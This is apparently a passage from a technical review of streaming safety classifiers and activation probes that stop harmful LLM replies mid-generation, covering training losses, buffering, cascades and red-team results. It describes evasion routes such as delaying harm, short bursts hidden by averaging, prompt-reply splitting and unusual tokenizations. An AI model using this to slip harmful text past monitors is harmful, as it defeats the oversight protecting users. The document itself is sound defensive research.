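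Rereading also wastes computation. Checking a 900-token reply from the beginning after every 32 tokens means reading nearly 14,000 tokens in total. A classifier built for streaming stores its intermediate results and processes each new token once.

### Predicting the whole reply from its beginning

A streaming classifier therefore needs to train on prefixes, but most datasets have only one label for each complete reply. If a harmful reply begins with "The", it isn't obvious how to label that prefix.

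In the Constitutional Classifiers of 2025, Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the whole reply. They fine-tuned a language model with an extra output that estimates, at each token, the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. For a reply with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), the loss is

*L* = λ*N* + Σ BCE(*y*, *pₜ*)

where *pₜ* is the estimate at token *t* and the sum runs over all the tokens. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is −log *pₜ* for a harmful reply and −log(1 − *pₜ*) for a harmless one. *N* is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. With its weight λ, it discourages the model from fitting the harm labels too narrowly.

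Labelling "The" as harmful when it opens a harmful reply does less damage than it seems to, because the same word also opens many harmless replies. If 1,000 training replies begin with the same five words and 30 of them are harmful, the classifier minimizes its loss on that prefix by estimating a 0.03 probability of harm. As a reply becomes more specific, the share of similar training replies that were harmful moves towards 0 or 1, and the estimate should follow. The classifier learns to predict whether a reply will become harmful, so it may stop the reply before the harmful part appears. These predictions depend on the mix of training data, so if nearly all the training replies with a certain opening were harmful, the classifier will tend to stop harmless replies that begin the same way.

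In use, the software can't take back a decision to stop, so all that matters is the highest score so far. Sharma and colleagues brought this into the training by gradually replacing each score with the highest one up to that point:

*pₜ* = (1 − ω)*sₜ* + ω max(*s*₁, …, *sₜ*)

Here *s* is the raw score, and ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless reply gets raw scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. When ω is 0, training penalizes the 0.7 once. When ω is 1, the three values become 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so training penalizes the 0.7 twice and would penalize it again at every later token. This teaches the classifier to raise its score only when it is confident. Sharma and colleagues didn't use the maximum from the start because the classifier would then learn only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

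### Labelling individual tokens

Li and colleagues instead labelled the tokens themselves. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies. A language model labelled each sentence of a reply as harmful or harmless, and software then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful.

They used these labels to train a classifier called the streaming content monitor, which learns two tasks. It scores every token, and at the last token it also judges the whole reply. The loss has a part for each task and a third part that keeps the two consistent:

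*L* = α*L*₁ + (1 − α)*L*₂ − β log(1 − *c* + *cm*)

*L*₁ is the loss on the token labels, *L*₂ is the loss on the reply label, and α and β are weights. The classifier's probability that the whole reply is harmful is *c*, and its highest token score is *m*. The last term is large only when the classifier gives the whole reply a high probability of harm but gives no token a high score. If *c* is 0.9 and *m* is 0.2, the expression in brackets is 0.28 and the penalty, before weighting, is 1.27. If *m* is also 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The whole-reply prediction is used only to improve training, and the finished monitor doesn't use it.

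The monitor counts the tokens it has scored as harmful and stops the reply when the count reaches a set number, *k*. Raising *k* increased the share of justified stops from about 84 to 98 percent but lowered the share of harmful replies caught from about 99 to 91 percent. On F1, a score that combines those two shares, the 7-billion-parameter monitor averaged 97.5 over harmful and harmless replies, while a classifier of the same size that read whole replies averaged 92.8.

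The token labels are questionable. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, reports that a manual inspection found substantial noise in them. It also argues that harm often lies in a combination of words. The verb "heat", for example, is harmless in most sentences, so labelling it harmful in one sentence teaches the classifier little about what makes that sentence harmful.

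To find where the harm starts in a harmful reply, the Qwen team had several language models continue each prefix of the reply, then ran a whole-reply classifier on the results. The last token of a prefix became a candidate if at least 85 percent of the continuations were classified as unsafe or controversial. Because some models will continue even a harmless opening in a harmful way, another model also had to classify the text so far as unsafe. The first token to pass both tests marked the boundary, and every later token was labeled harmful. Qwen3Guard-Stream scores about two points lower on average than the version that reads finished replies, a small loss given that it can stop a reply early.

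Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, also sampled continuations, but trained their classifier, StreamGuard, to predict the average harm score of 16 of them. The two methods differ on a reply that begins with a promise of bomb instructions but doesn't contain any yet. Qwen3Guard-Stream should let it continue, while StreamGuard should give it a high score. On a set of harmless replies with alarming words, the largest versions of StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream had nearly the same false alarm rate (4.5 and 4.6 percent), although one might expect forecasting to stop more replies that would have stayed harmless.

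### How much the user sees, and how long the user waits

Suppose a model writes a 900-token reply at 50 tokens a second, which takes 18 seconds. The first 300 tokens are harmless and the rest are harmful. A streaming classifier flags the reply at token 360, after 7.2 seconds.

| How the product shows the reply | Harmful tokens shown | Wait before any text appears |
|---|---|---|
| Streams it and stops at the flag | 60 | None |
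| Streams it behind a 100-token buffer and stops at the flag | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Withholds it until a late check | 0 | 18 seconds |
| Shows all of it, then withdraws it after a late check | 600 | None |

With the buffer, the screen runs 100 tokens behind the model, so the user has seen only the first 260 tokens when the classifier raises its flag. If the classifier needs *d* tokens to recognize the harm and the buffer holds *b* tokens, the leak is *d* − *b* tokens, or zero if the buffer is larger. A classifier that needed 150 tokens would leak 50 through the same buffer. For harmless users, the reply starts two seconds late but is complete at the same time as before, because the software can release the last 100 tokens together once the model finishes.

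Withdrawing a reply protects only against readers who are slow or not looking for harmful text. By the time the late check can begin, the first harmful words have been on the screen for 12 seconds, and anyone recording the stream already has the whole reply. If a product instead withdrew the text as soon as the streaming classifier flagged it, 60 harmful tokens would have appeared, and the first would have been on the screen for 1.2 seconds.

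These figures leave out the classifier's own running time. *ADTGuard* (2026) measured about 2.3 milliseconds of added delay per token for a system that checks every token, or about two seconds over 900 tokens. Lenin and colleagues report 0.37 milliseconds per token, but that is the time for one step divided by the 64 replies the classifier handles at once. A verdict on each token still takes 23.7 milliseconds, while a model writing 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds. Unless it scored several tokens in one step, the classifier would be 1.3 seconds behind by token 360, and the leak in the example would more than double. Lenin and colleagues expect better engineering to shorten the step considerably for a single reply.

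A probe avoids most of this delay because it uses activations that the model has already computed. The *SingProbe Technical Report* states that its probe adds less than 0.5 percent overhead. Developers can also buffer a more natural unit of text, such as a sentence. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a research system that checks completed sentences while the model continues writing and releases only those that pass. The classifier can then judge a whole thought at once, but the size of the buffer varies with sentence length.

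### How early harm can be detected

Li and colleagues report that the streaming content monitor caught about half of the harmful replies within the first 10 percent of their tokens and over 80 percent of them within the first 30 percent. On average, it stopped a reply after 18 percent of its tokens. These figures measure how far into a reply the monitor stopped it, not how much harmful text came before the stop. If a 900-token reply is harmful from its first word, stopping it after 18 percent still lets 162 tokens through.

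Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, asked how well classifiers trained on complete replies work when given only the beginning of a reply. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models, which produced 41,944 usable prompt-reply pairs. Another language model labelled a reply as harmful if the reply complied with a malicious request. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, its labels matched one human annotator's 95 percent of the time and another's 93 percent of the time.

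The label on the prompt agreed with the label on the reply in only 50.46 percent of pairs. About half of the prompts were labeled malicious, but only 3.66 percent of the replies were harmful, because the models usually refused or answered safely. Blocking every prompt labeled malicious would have prevented mostly safe replies. Of the 509 prompts that led at least one model to give a harmful reply, only 18 did so for all seven. The prompt and reply labels disagreed partly because of how they were defined. Many of the malicious prompts were prompt injections, attempts to make a model ignore its instructions, and a model can follow one without writing anything harmful.

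Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on complete replies and tested them on the beginnings of replies. They scored each classifier by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which measures how well it ranks harmful replies above harmless ones. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.036 here because about 3.6 percent of the replies in the test data were harmful. Given the first 30 percent of a reply, the classifiers scored about 85 to 95 percent as high as they did on complete replies.

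Given only the prompt, four of the five classifiers already scored between 0.38 and 0.51, or 55 to 72 percent of their scores with the complete reply. Llama Guard gives better evidence that the beginning of a reply is informative, because it scored 0.05 with the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30 percent of the reply and 0.885 at the end.

The result makes sense because a classifier that reads the opening can often recognize a stock refusal. The opening helps show whether the model decided to refuse, but it is much less useful for judging a reply that starts innocently and turns harmful later. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knew about the checks could delay the harmful part. They also didn't run a complete system that stops replies, so they have no figures for how much harmful text would get through or how many harmless replies would be blocked.

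### Replies that turn harmful late

High average scores can hide failures on late harm because the usual datasets contain little of it. In the first set of training data for HaloGuard 2.0, only 2.2 percent of the 144,721 harmful replies had any harmless text before the harm. A classifier can do well on such data by judging the prompt. In FineHarm, about 99 percent of the harmful replies answered harmful prompts, so flagging every reply to a harmful prompt would catch nearly all of them, and about two thirds of the flags would be correct. The streaming content monitor does much better than this rule, so it must also use the reply, but the prompt makes its task much easier.

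The Qwen team's timing test has the same weakness. Human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each of 813 harmful replies, but a footnote by Kavumba and colleagues says this was the reply's opening sentence in 91 percent of them. The first flag from Qwen3Guard-Stream fell in the marked sentence about 86 percent of the time. Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the same replies. It flagged 92.6 percent of them by the end of the marked sentence and 2.5 percent later, and missed the harm in 4.9 percent.

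That leaves about 73 replies that turned harmful later. StreamGuard flagged the harm late or missed it in about 60 replies overall. Depending on how many of those 60 were among the 73, it was on time for anywhere from 18 to 100 percent of the replies that turned harmful later, and the published averages are consistent with either extreme. A flag also counts as on time however early it comes, so a classifier that flagged every reply at the first token would get a perfect score on this measure.

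Lenin and colleagues built a test that such a classifier would fail. It has 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one turns harmful partway through and the other stays harmless. The classifier has to flag the harmful reply and pass the other. After the initial training, HaloGuard did this for only 13.9 percent of the pairs. It flagged both replies in 45.8 percent and neither in 40.4 percent. It never flagged only the harmless reply, which suggests that it was reacting to their shared prompt. Its median first flag on the harmful replies came 40 tokens before the harm began, which would have looked like excellent early detection in a test of speed alone.

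Lenin and colleagues then trained a copy of the classifier on 106,043 further replies, in which about half of the harmful ones began harmlessly. The copy learned to detect late harm but did worse on standard tests, so the released model averages its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round of this training, the copy detected 72.6 percent of the late harm. An equal average of the two models detected only 47.6 percent, but had the better F1 on the standard tests, 81.0 compared with 76.3. A developer choosing by F1 would therefore have picked the model that missed more than half of the late harm. The released model comes from a later round and may do better or worse. The late-harm test also favours classifiers trained on the further replies, because the same team produced both in the same way.

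Ant Group's SingStreamBench benchmark provides a second measurement. Some of its harmful replies begin with background information, a disclaimer or answers to harmless questions, and it also includes wholly safe replies with similar openings. The main version has 210 examples checked by people, and a larger version has 2,428. The measure is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful token higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Qwen3Guard-Stream models scored about 0.95 on FineHarm but only 0.83 to 0.89 on the two versions of SingStreamBench.

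The same benchmark shows that the training method matters. Ant Group trained one probe with the reply's label counting equally at every token, and another, SingProbe, with more weight on the tokens that the probe already considered risky. This weighting reduces the influence of the harmless opening of a harmful reply and concentrates training on false alarms in harmless replies. On FineHarm, the two probes scored almost the same, at 0.947 and 0.955. On the main version of SingStreamBench, SingProbe scored 0.960 and the simpler probe 0.918, with the advantage mainly in replies where the harm came late. Ant Group designed both the probe and the benchmark, so an independent test would be more convincing. The scores also measure how well a probe ranks tokens, not how much harmful text would get through at a particular threshold.

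Detecting harm early is even harder when models write out their reasoning. On 569 examples that included reasoning text, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the harm within 128 tokens in about 66.8 percent of cases. If that delay is typical, a 128-token buffer would let harmful text through in about a third of cases. This matters less in products that hide the reasoning, because a classifier that flags the reasoning can stop the reply before the visible answer begins.

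HaloGuard was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, including the prompt. For longer replies it scores two stretches of that length, one at the beginning and one at the end, so at least 1,900 tokens in the middle of a 6,000-token reply would go unread. The software also can't place the final stretch until the model has finished, so the streaming classifier can check that part only after the whole reply is written. There appears to be no published measurement of how often any of these classifiers misses harm in replies longer than the text it can read at once.

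### How much harm escaped before the stop

The number of leaked tokens is an imperfect measure of damage, because 60 tokens may contain a vague introduction or the one detail an attacker needed. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues tested whether the leaked text was harmful in itself. They used 10,000 replies from jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, and their input and output classifiers together blocked 96.70 percent of the attempts.

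For each attempt that only the output classifier had blocked, the researchers cut the reply at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared each shortened reply with an answer from a version of Claude without safety training, and judged 117 harmful.

Sharma and colleagues report the 117 late stops as 1.17 percent of the 10,000 jailbreak attempts. The share of the output classifier's stops that came too late is higher, because many attempts never reached that stage. They don't say how many replies they shortened, but the share would be 2.3 percent if it was 5,000 and 11.7 percent if it was 1,000. Counting the 117 as failures lowers the whole system's coverage from 96.70 to 95.53 percent. It also raises the number of failures by about a third, from the 330 attempts that the classifiers didn't block at all to 447.

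The result is good evidence that this system usually stopped early enough on this kind of attack. That conclusion depends on the surrounding software stopping the text at exactly the flagged token, which the faulty software in the earlier public test did not do. It also depends on where the harm began in the sampled replies, which Sharma and colleagues don't report.

### Buffering and withdrawal in commercial services

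Cloud companies let customers choose between protection and speed. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its Azure OpenAI Service by default holds generated text in a buffer until the filters have passed it. In asynchronous mode, the service sends the text immediately while the filters run alongside. If a filter flags the text, the stream stops, but Microsoft guarantees only that the flag will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. That is roughly 200 to 250 tokens of English, about four times the leak in the example above. Microsoft advises customers who use this mode to add safeguards, such as removing text already on the screen.

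Amazon's 2025 documentation for Bedrock Guardrails describes the same choice. In synchronous mode, the service checks each piece of the reply before sending it. In asynchronous mode, it sends pieces as soon as they are available and blocks later ones once it finds a problem, so users may already have seen inappropriate content.

The right setting depends on how much harm a short leak could do. A rude sentence that is deleted after a few seconds does limited harm, but a few lines of a weapon recipe remain useful to anyone who copied them. Lenin and colleagues therefore advise holding back a short buffer of text for the most severe harms. Mishra and colleagues suggest withholding the opening of a reply until the first check, and continuing to block prompts outright in the most severe categories.

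### Why withdrawal can't undo an agent's actions

All these designs assume that a person reads the reply. When a model works as an agent, software carries out some of its output as commands, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. Suppose that at token 340 in the example, the model finishes a command to send an email. The software sends it at once, and the classifier raises its flag 0.4 seconds later, when removing the command from the screen can no longer stop the email.

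A buffer helps only if the software that carries out commands also has to wait for the buffered output. In many systems that software receives the model's output directly, and the buffer delays only the display. A service can hold each command until a classifier has checked all of it. This late check adds little delay because most commands are short. The service can also delay permanent actions or replace them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a recycling folder.

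The published detection rates don't show how well such a check would work. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot and left other uses as an open question, while Lenin and colleagues say HaloGuard 2.0 is not meant to judge commands or actions. A command to delete a folder may also contain no harmful words. Whether it does damage depends on the folder's contents and the user's request, and a classifier that reads only the model's output has access to neither.

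## Judging the reply together with its prompt

A classifier that reads only the model's output also lacks context in ordinary chat. "About two hours at 180 degrees" is harmless after a question about roasting lamb but could be a step in making something dangerous after a different question. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 had this weakness because one classifier read only the prompt and another read only the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past both by spreading the harmful meaning across the prompt and the reply so that neither looked dangerous by itself.

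Disguising an exchange in this way tends to make the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2 percent to 49 percent under one disguise and 32.3 percent under another. The gap between those two results is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

### One classifier for the whole exchange

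Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with its prompt. It first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the model writes, the classifier checks the reply a few tokens at a time, using the whole conversation so far. It reuses stored intermediate results, so it doesn't have to reprocess the prompt at each check.

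Judging the reply together with its prompt gives the classifier a second chance to catch requests that are hard to recognize in the prompt, since their meaning often becomes clear once the model starts to answer. Coded language in a reply is also easier to interpret next to the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training for this change. They ran their input classifier, which they had fine-tuned from Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on replies as well. It was larger than the older output classifier, so the amount of computation rose by half.

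An unusual string in the prompt may disturb a classifier that reads both the prompt and the reply, though it can't directly disturb one that reads only the reply. Retokenization should be harmless if the classifier runs as a separate program and receives the conversation as text, because its own tokenizer then splits the text in the usual way. Misspellings and stray characters are part of the text, so they still reach the classifier.

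### A score for every token

Running a second language model over every conversation takes a lot of compute, and a probe avoids most of that computation by reusing the protected model's activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in an earlier study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that a simple probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the protected model.

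The probe in the 2026 system computes a score *z* at each token *t* and converts it into a probability of harm *p*:

*zₜ* = *w* · *hₜ* + *b*

*pₜ* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*zₜ*))

Here *h* is the activations at that token from all the model's layers, joined end to end in one list, and *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training. A score of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, −3 about 5 percent and 4 about 98 percent. The formula uses the activations at only one token, but those depend on the prompt and the whole reply up to that point, so the probe judges the exchange too.

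For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, the score takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

To keep a single spurious spike from stopping a harmless reply, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the latest 16 scores:

*z̄ₜ* = (*zₜ* + *zₜ*₋₁ + … + *zₜ*₋₁₅) / 16

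If fifteen tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3 and the probe doesn't trigger. It triggers only when the reply looks harmful over a stretch of text.

### Learning from one label per exchange

Like the 2025 classifiers, the probe must learn to score every token from a single label per exchange. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the earlier loss with one that depends mainly on the tokens with the highest scores. For an exchange with label *y* (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), it is

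*L* = Σ *aₜ* BCE(*y*, *p̄ₜ*)

*aₜ* = exp(*z̄ₜ*/τ) / Σₛ exp(*z̄ₛ*/τ)

where *p̄* is the probability that corresponds to the averaged score and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, as before. The weights *a* add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how unequal they are. Near zero, only the highest score counts, while a very high temperature makes all the tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues used a temperature of 1.

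Suppose a reply has averaged scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three points. Their exponentials are about 0.05, 0.14 and 54.6, and dividing each by the sum of all three gives the weights.

| Averaged score | Weight | Loss if the exchange is harmful | Loss if it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | 3.05 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.002 | 2.13 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| Weighted total | | 0.03 | 4.00 |
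| Plain average | | 1.73 | 1.40 |

If the reply opens harmlessly and turns harmful at the third point, these scores are right. A plain average would still give a high loss of 1.73 because of the low scores on the opening. The weighted loss is 0.03, because the first two points have almost no weight. If the whole exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and weighting raises the loss from 1.40 to 4.00. This heavier penalty for false alarms suits a streaming classifier.

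The difference matters most when harmful and harmless replies begin with the same words. If half of the training replies with a certain opening turn harmful, a plain average pushes the probe towards a probability of 50 percent throughout the opening. Under the weighted loss, the probe can score the opening low in both kinds of reply while adding almost nothing to the loss.

This freedom depends on a high score somewhere else. If the harmful reply had scored −3, −2 and −4, the weights would be 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09 and the loss 2.52, so training would push the scores up. But the loss doesn't depend on the order of the scores. A harmful reply that scored 4, −2 and −3 would also have a loss of 0.03, even if all its harm came at the end. Only training on harmless replies that begin in a similar way teaches the probe to avoid such early high scores.

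Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They built a probe for Reflection AI's model Beam to detect help with cyberattacks during long agent sessions. They used nearly the same loss, but treated the weights as fixed numbers during training. They trained one version with a single label for each session, and another with separate labels for short passages, which a language model had divided and labelled.

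Both versions of the probes were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only thresholds with false alarm rates up to 10 percent. The probes trained on passage labels scored 0.84 to 0.86 at picking out harmful passages of the model's own output, while those trained on session labels scored 0.61 to 0.62. The probes trained on session labels did slightly better at recognizing which sessions contained harm anywhere, scoring 0.95 to 0.96 compared with 0.94 to 0.95. A probe trained on one label per session can therefore learn to detect harm without learning to locate it. The typical session was about 19,000 tokens long, so this problem is probably milder in short chats.

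Passage labels did not fully solve the timing problem either. The finished probe's first alarm came before the first harmful passage in 10 percent of 2,828 harmful sessions, during it in 56 percent, and after it in 28 percent. The probe missed the other 6 percent.

### What averaging can miss

Averaging delays the alarm, and it can hide a short burst of harm entirely. Suppose harmless tokens score −4, harmful tokens score 6 and the alarm sounds when the average rises above 0. After *k* harmful tokens in a row, the average is

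(6*k* − 4(16 − *k*)) / 16 = (10*k* − 64) / 16

This is −0.25 after six tokens and 0.375 after seven, so a harmful passage would set off the alarm only at its seventh token. A passage of six tokens, perhaps a temperature and a quantity, would never set it off. Harm in the last few words of a reply is especially easy to overlook, because the reply may end before the alarm goes off.

The example is somewhat pessimistic. Activations also reflect earlier text, so scores may stay high after a short harmful passage, long enough for the average to rise. This doesn't happen when the passage ends the reply, because no text follows it. A service could cover that case with one more check on the finished reply.

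In the deployed system, the software uses an exponential moving average in place of the 16-token average:

*eₜ* = α*zₜ* + (1 − α)*eₜ*₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose weight. The software has to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. Recent tokens count most, so this average usually reacts sooner to a change, but it can still hide a short enough burst.

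Cunningham and colleagues tried several window lengths on recorded jailbreak attempts. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or much longer ones let more attacks through. The test can't show how often short harmful passages get through, because it counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even after most of the harmful text. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this may understate the attackers' success.

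*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google DeepMind of a window that is far too long. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to train probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed among large amounts of program code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

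| How the probe combined its token scores | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest individual tokens | 0.4% | 7.8% |

The probes also differed in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the window, but the pattern makes sense. Averaging over a whole prompt drowns out the signal from a short request, while relying on individual tokens gives a long harmless prompt hundreds of thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. These probes checked only prompts, but long replies raise the same problem.

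The best averaging window also depends on the probe. Alfano and colleagues used a small recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens. They compared averaging over four tokens with no averaging, and their final design used no averaging.

### Sending suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier

A cascade is a sequence of classifiers in which a lightweight one checks everything and a more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so developers can set a low threshold there.

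Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models, both exchange classifiers. The second was a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the first needed about a third as much compute. About 10 percent of traffic went on to the second stage. The cascade therefore used about 43 percent of the compute needed to check everything with the larger classifier, with 33 percent for the first stage and 10 percent for the second. More than three quarters of the cascade's compute went to the first stage, which was meant to be lightweight.

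The production system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the probe as its first stage. The probe runs on every exchange and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

For the exchanges that go on to the second stage, the software combines both scores:

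*z* = 0.55*z*ₚᵣₒᵦₑ + 0.45*z*꜀ₗₐₛₛᵢfᵢₑᵣ

Suppose the system stops a reply when the combined score is above 0. If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −5, the combined score is −0.6 and the reply continues. With the same probe score and a classifier score of 2, the combined score is 2.55 and the system stops the reply.

The larger classifier can prevent the probe's false alarms, but it never receives an exchange that the probe scored too low to send on. If the probe sends on 97 of 100 harmful exchanges, the whole system can't stop more than 97, however good the second stage is. The escalation threshold therefore matters as much for coverage as the final threshold.

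The cascade designed by Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind allows prompts with very low probe scores, blocks those with very high scores, and has a language model decide the rest. Consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 8 percent of prompts gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or Flash alone. The error bars overlap, so the reduction in computation is better established than the gain in accuracy.

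Anthropic has also added a late check that judges the whole exchange. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction after each reply to assess the conversation for possible misuse. Like the probe, this check saves computation by reusing what the model has already processed. With Claude Fable 5 and a false alarm rate of 1 percent, it flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of those the classifier labeled high priority. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which may itself have missed some harm.

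### Partly different errors

Combining two classifiers helps most when they fail on different exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts by people whose attempts were not in the training data. They set each classifier to refuse 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chat logs.

The probe alone let about 1.4 percent of the attacks succeed. It did better than the smaller of the two language-model classifiers and nearly as well as the larger one, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Probes that used fewer of the model's layers did worse. Averaging the probe's score with the larger classifier's worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining the two language-model classifiers, which takes more compute.

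The combination may have an advantage because the probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two language models did, as measured by the correlations between their scores. This evidence is indirect, because two classifiers can rank attacks differently and still miss the same few. The researchers also chose the best weighting on the same attacks that they used for the test, which makes the result look a little better than it should. Equal weights did almost as well, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on that choice.

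Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern. On requests modified with publicly known jailbreak methods, the probe they selected missed 2.4 percent and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7 percent. When another model had rewritten the requests as part of a story, the probe missed 42.5 percent and Flash missed 20.7 percent. Alfano and colleagues also found that the better detector depended on the input. In agent sessions, their probe detected 93.1 percent of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a general language model given the safety policy as a prompt, detected 72.7 percent. On single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false alarm rates.

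Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that probes are also harder to fool, because a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. One reason to doubt this is that Wolf and colleagues' refusal probe missed most harmful requests when a search chose where to cut the text into tokens. A probe can't avoid unusual tokens by tokenizing the text again, because it uses the activations those tokens produced.

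Unlike Wolf and colleagues' probe, Anthropic's has some protection against unusual tokenizations because it keeps running through the reply. The reply normally has canonical tokens, and Chua and colleagues found that signs of harm reappear in the activations as a model writes a harmful answer. Cunningham and colleagues don't report results for unusual tokenizations, so how much this helps is unknown.

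### The red-teaming results

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four designs in turn. Participants looked for a method that would make the model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of key details. The researchers counted a serious failure when one method got answers to at least six questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's.

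The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. For an observed count of 1, the 95 percent interval for the expected count is 0.025 to 5.6. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 to 28 failures per million.

| Design | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | 95% interval |
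|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap. A more direct comparison is to calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The production system received 22 percent of the queries sent to it and the oldest design combined, so if the two had the same true failure rate, it should have had about three of their 14 failures. It would have had one or none about 15 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 25 percent for the exchange classifier and 11 percent for the two-stage cascade. On these counts alone, none of the three is convincingly better than the oldest design.

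Together, the three newer designs had 8 failures in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the oldest design, a result this favourable would occur about 4.5 percent of the time. This is moderate evidence that judging the exchange as a whole reduces serious failures, but it isn't enough to rank the three designs. Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half matches the observed rates, but two failures are too few to establish how large the improvement was.

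The production system's test was also too small to show a clear advantage. Even with no failures in 198,000 queries, the upper end of its interval would have been 18.6 per million, almost the same as the oldest design's measured rate.

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because queries aren't independent. An attacker may send thousands of queries while developing one method, and a skilled attacker may find several related methods. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and sent about 114 queries an hour, so a single query represents very little work.

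The time needed to find a failure is another measure of a defense's strength. Participants found four methods that got answers to all eight questions from the oldest design, after an average of 27 hours by their own reports. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the two-stage cascade or the production system. The five serious failures of the two-stage cascade took 33 hours on average to find, and the production system's only serious failure took 30. These times come from so few attacks that one unusually skilled participant could change them substantially.

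Anthropic's summary says that no one in the program had found a universal jailbreak for the production system. This is true if a universal jailbreak must get the model to answer all eight questions in sufficient detail. But the usual definition requires success on only most of the questions, and the one serious failure meets it because the model answered at least six of the eight.

### Computing cost and refusals

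The reductions in computation are much larger than the measured differences in robustness and don't depend on a handful of events. The amounts of computation below are relative to the oldest of the four designs.

| Design | Computing cost | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade of language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
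| Production system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The production system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1 percent to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 when they moved from the exchange classifier to the two-stage cascade, but a threefold reduction came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier rather than from the cascade itself.

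In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its verdicts. It would have refused 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false refusal rate could be lower.

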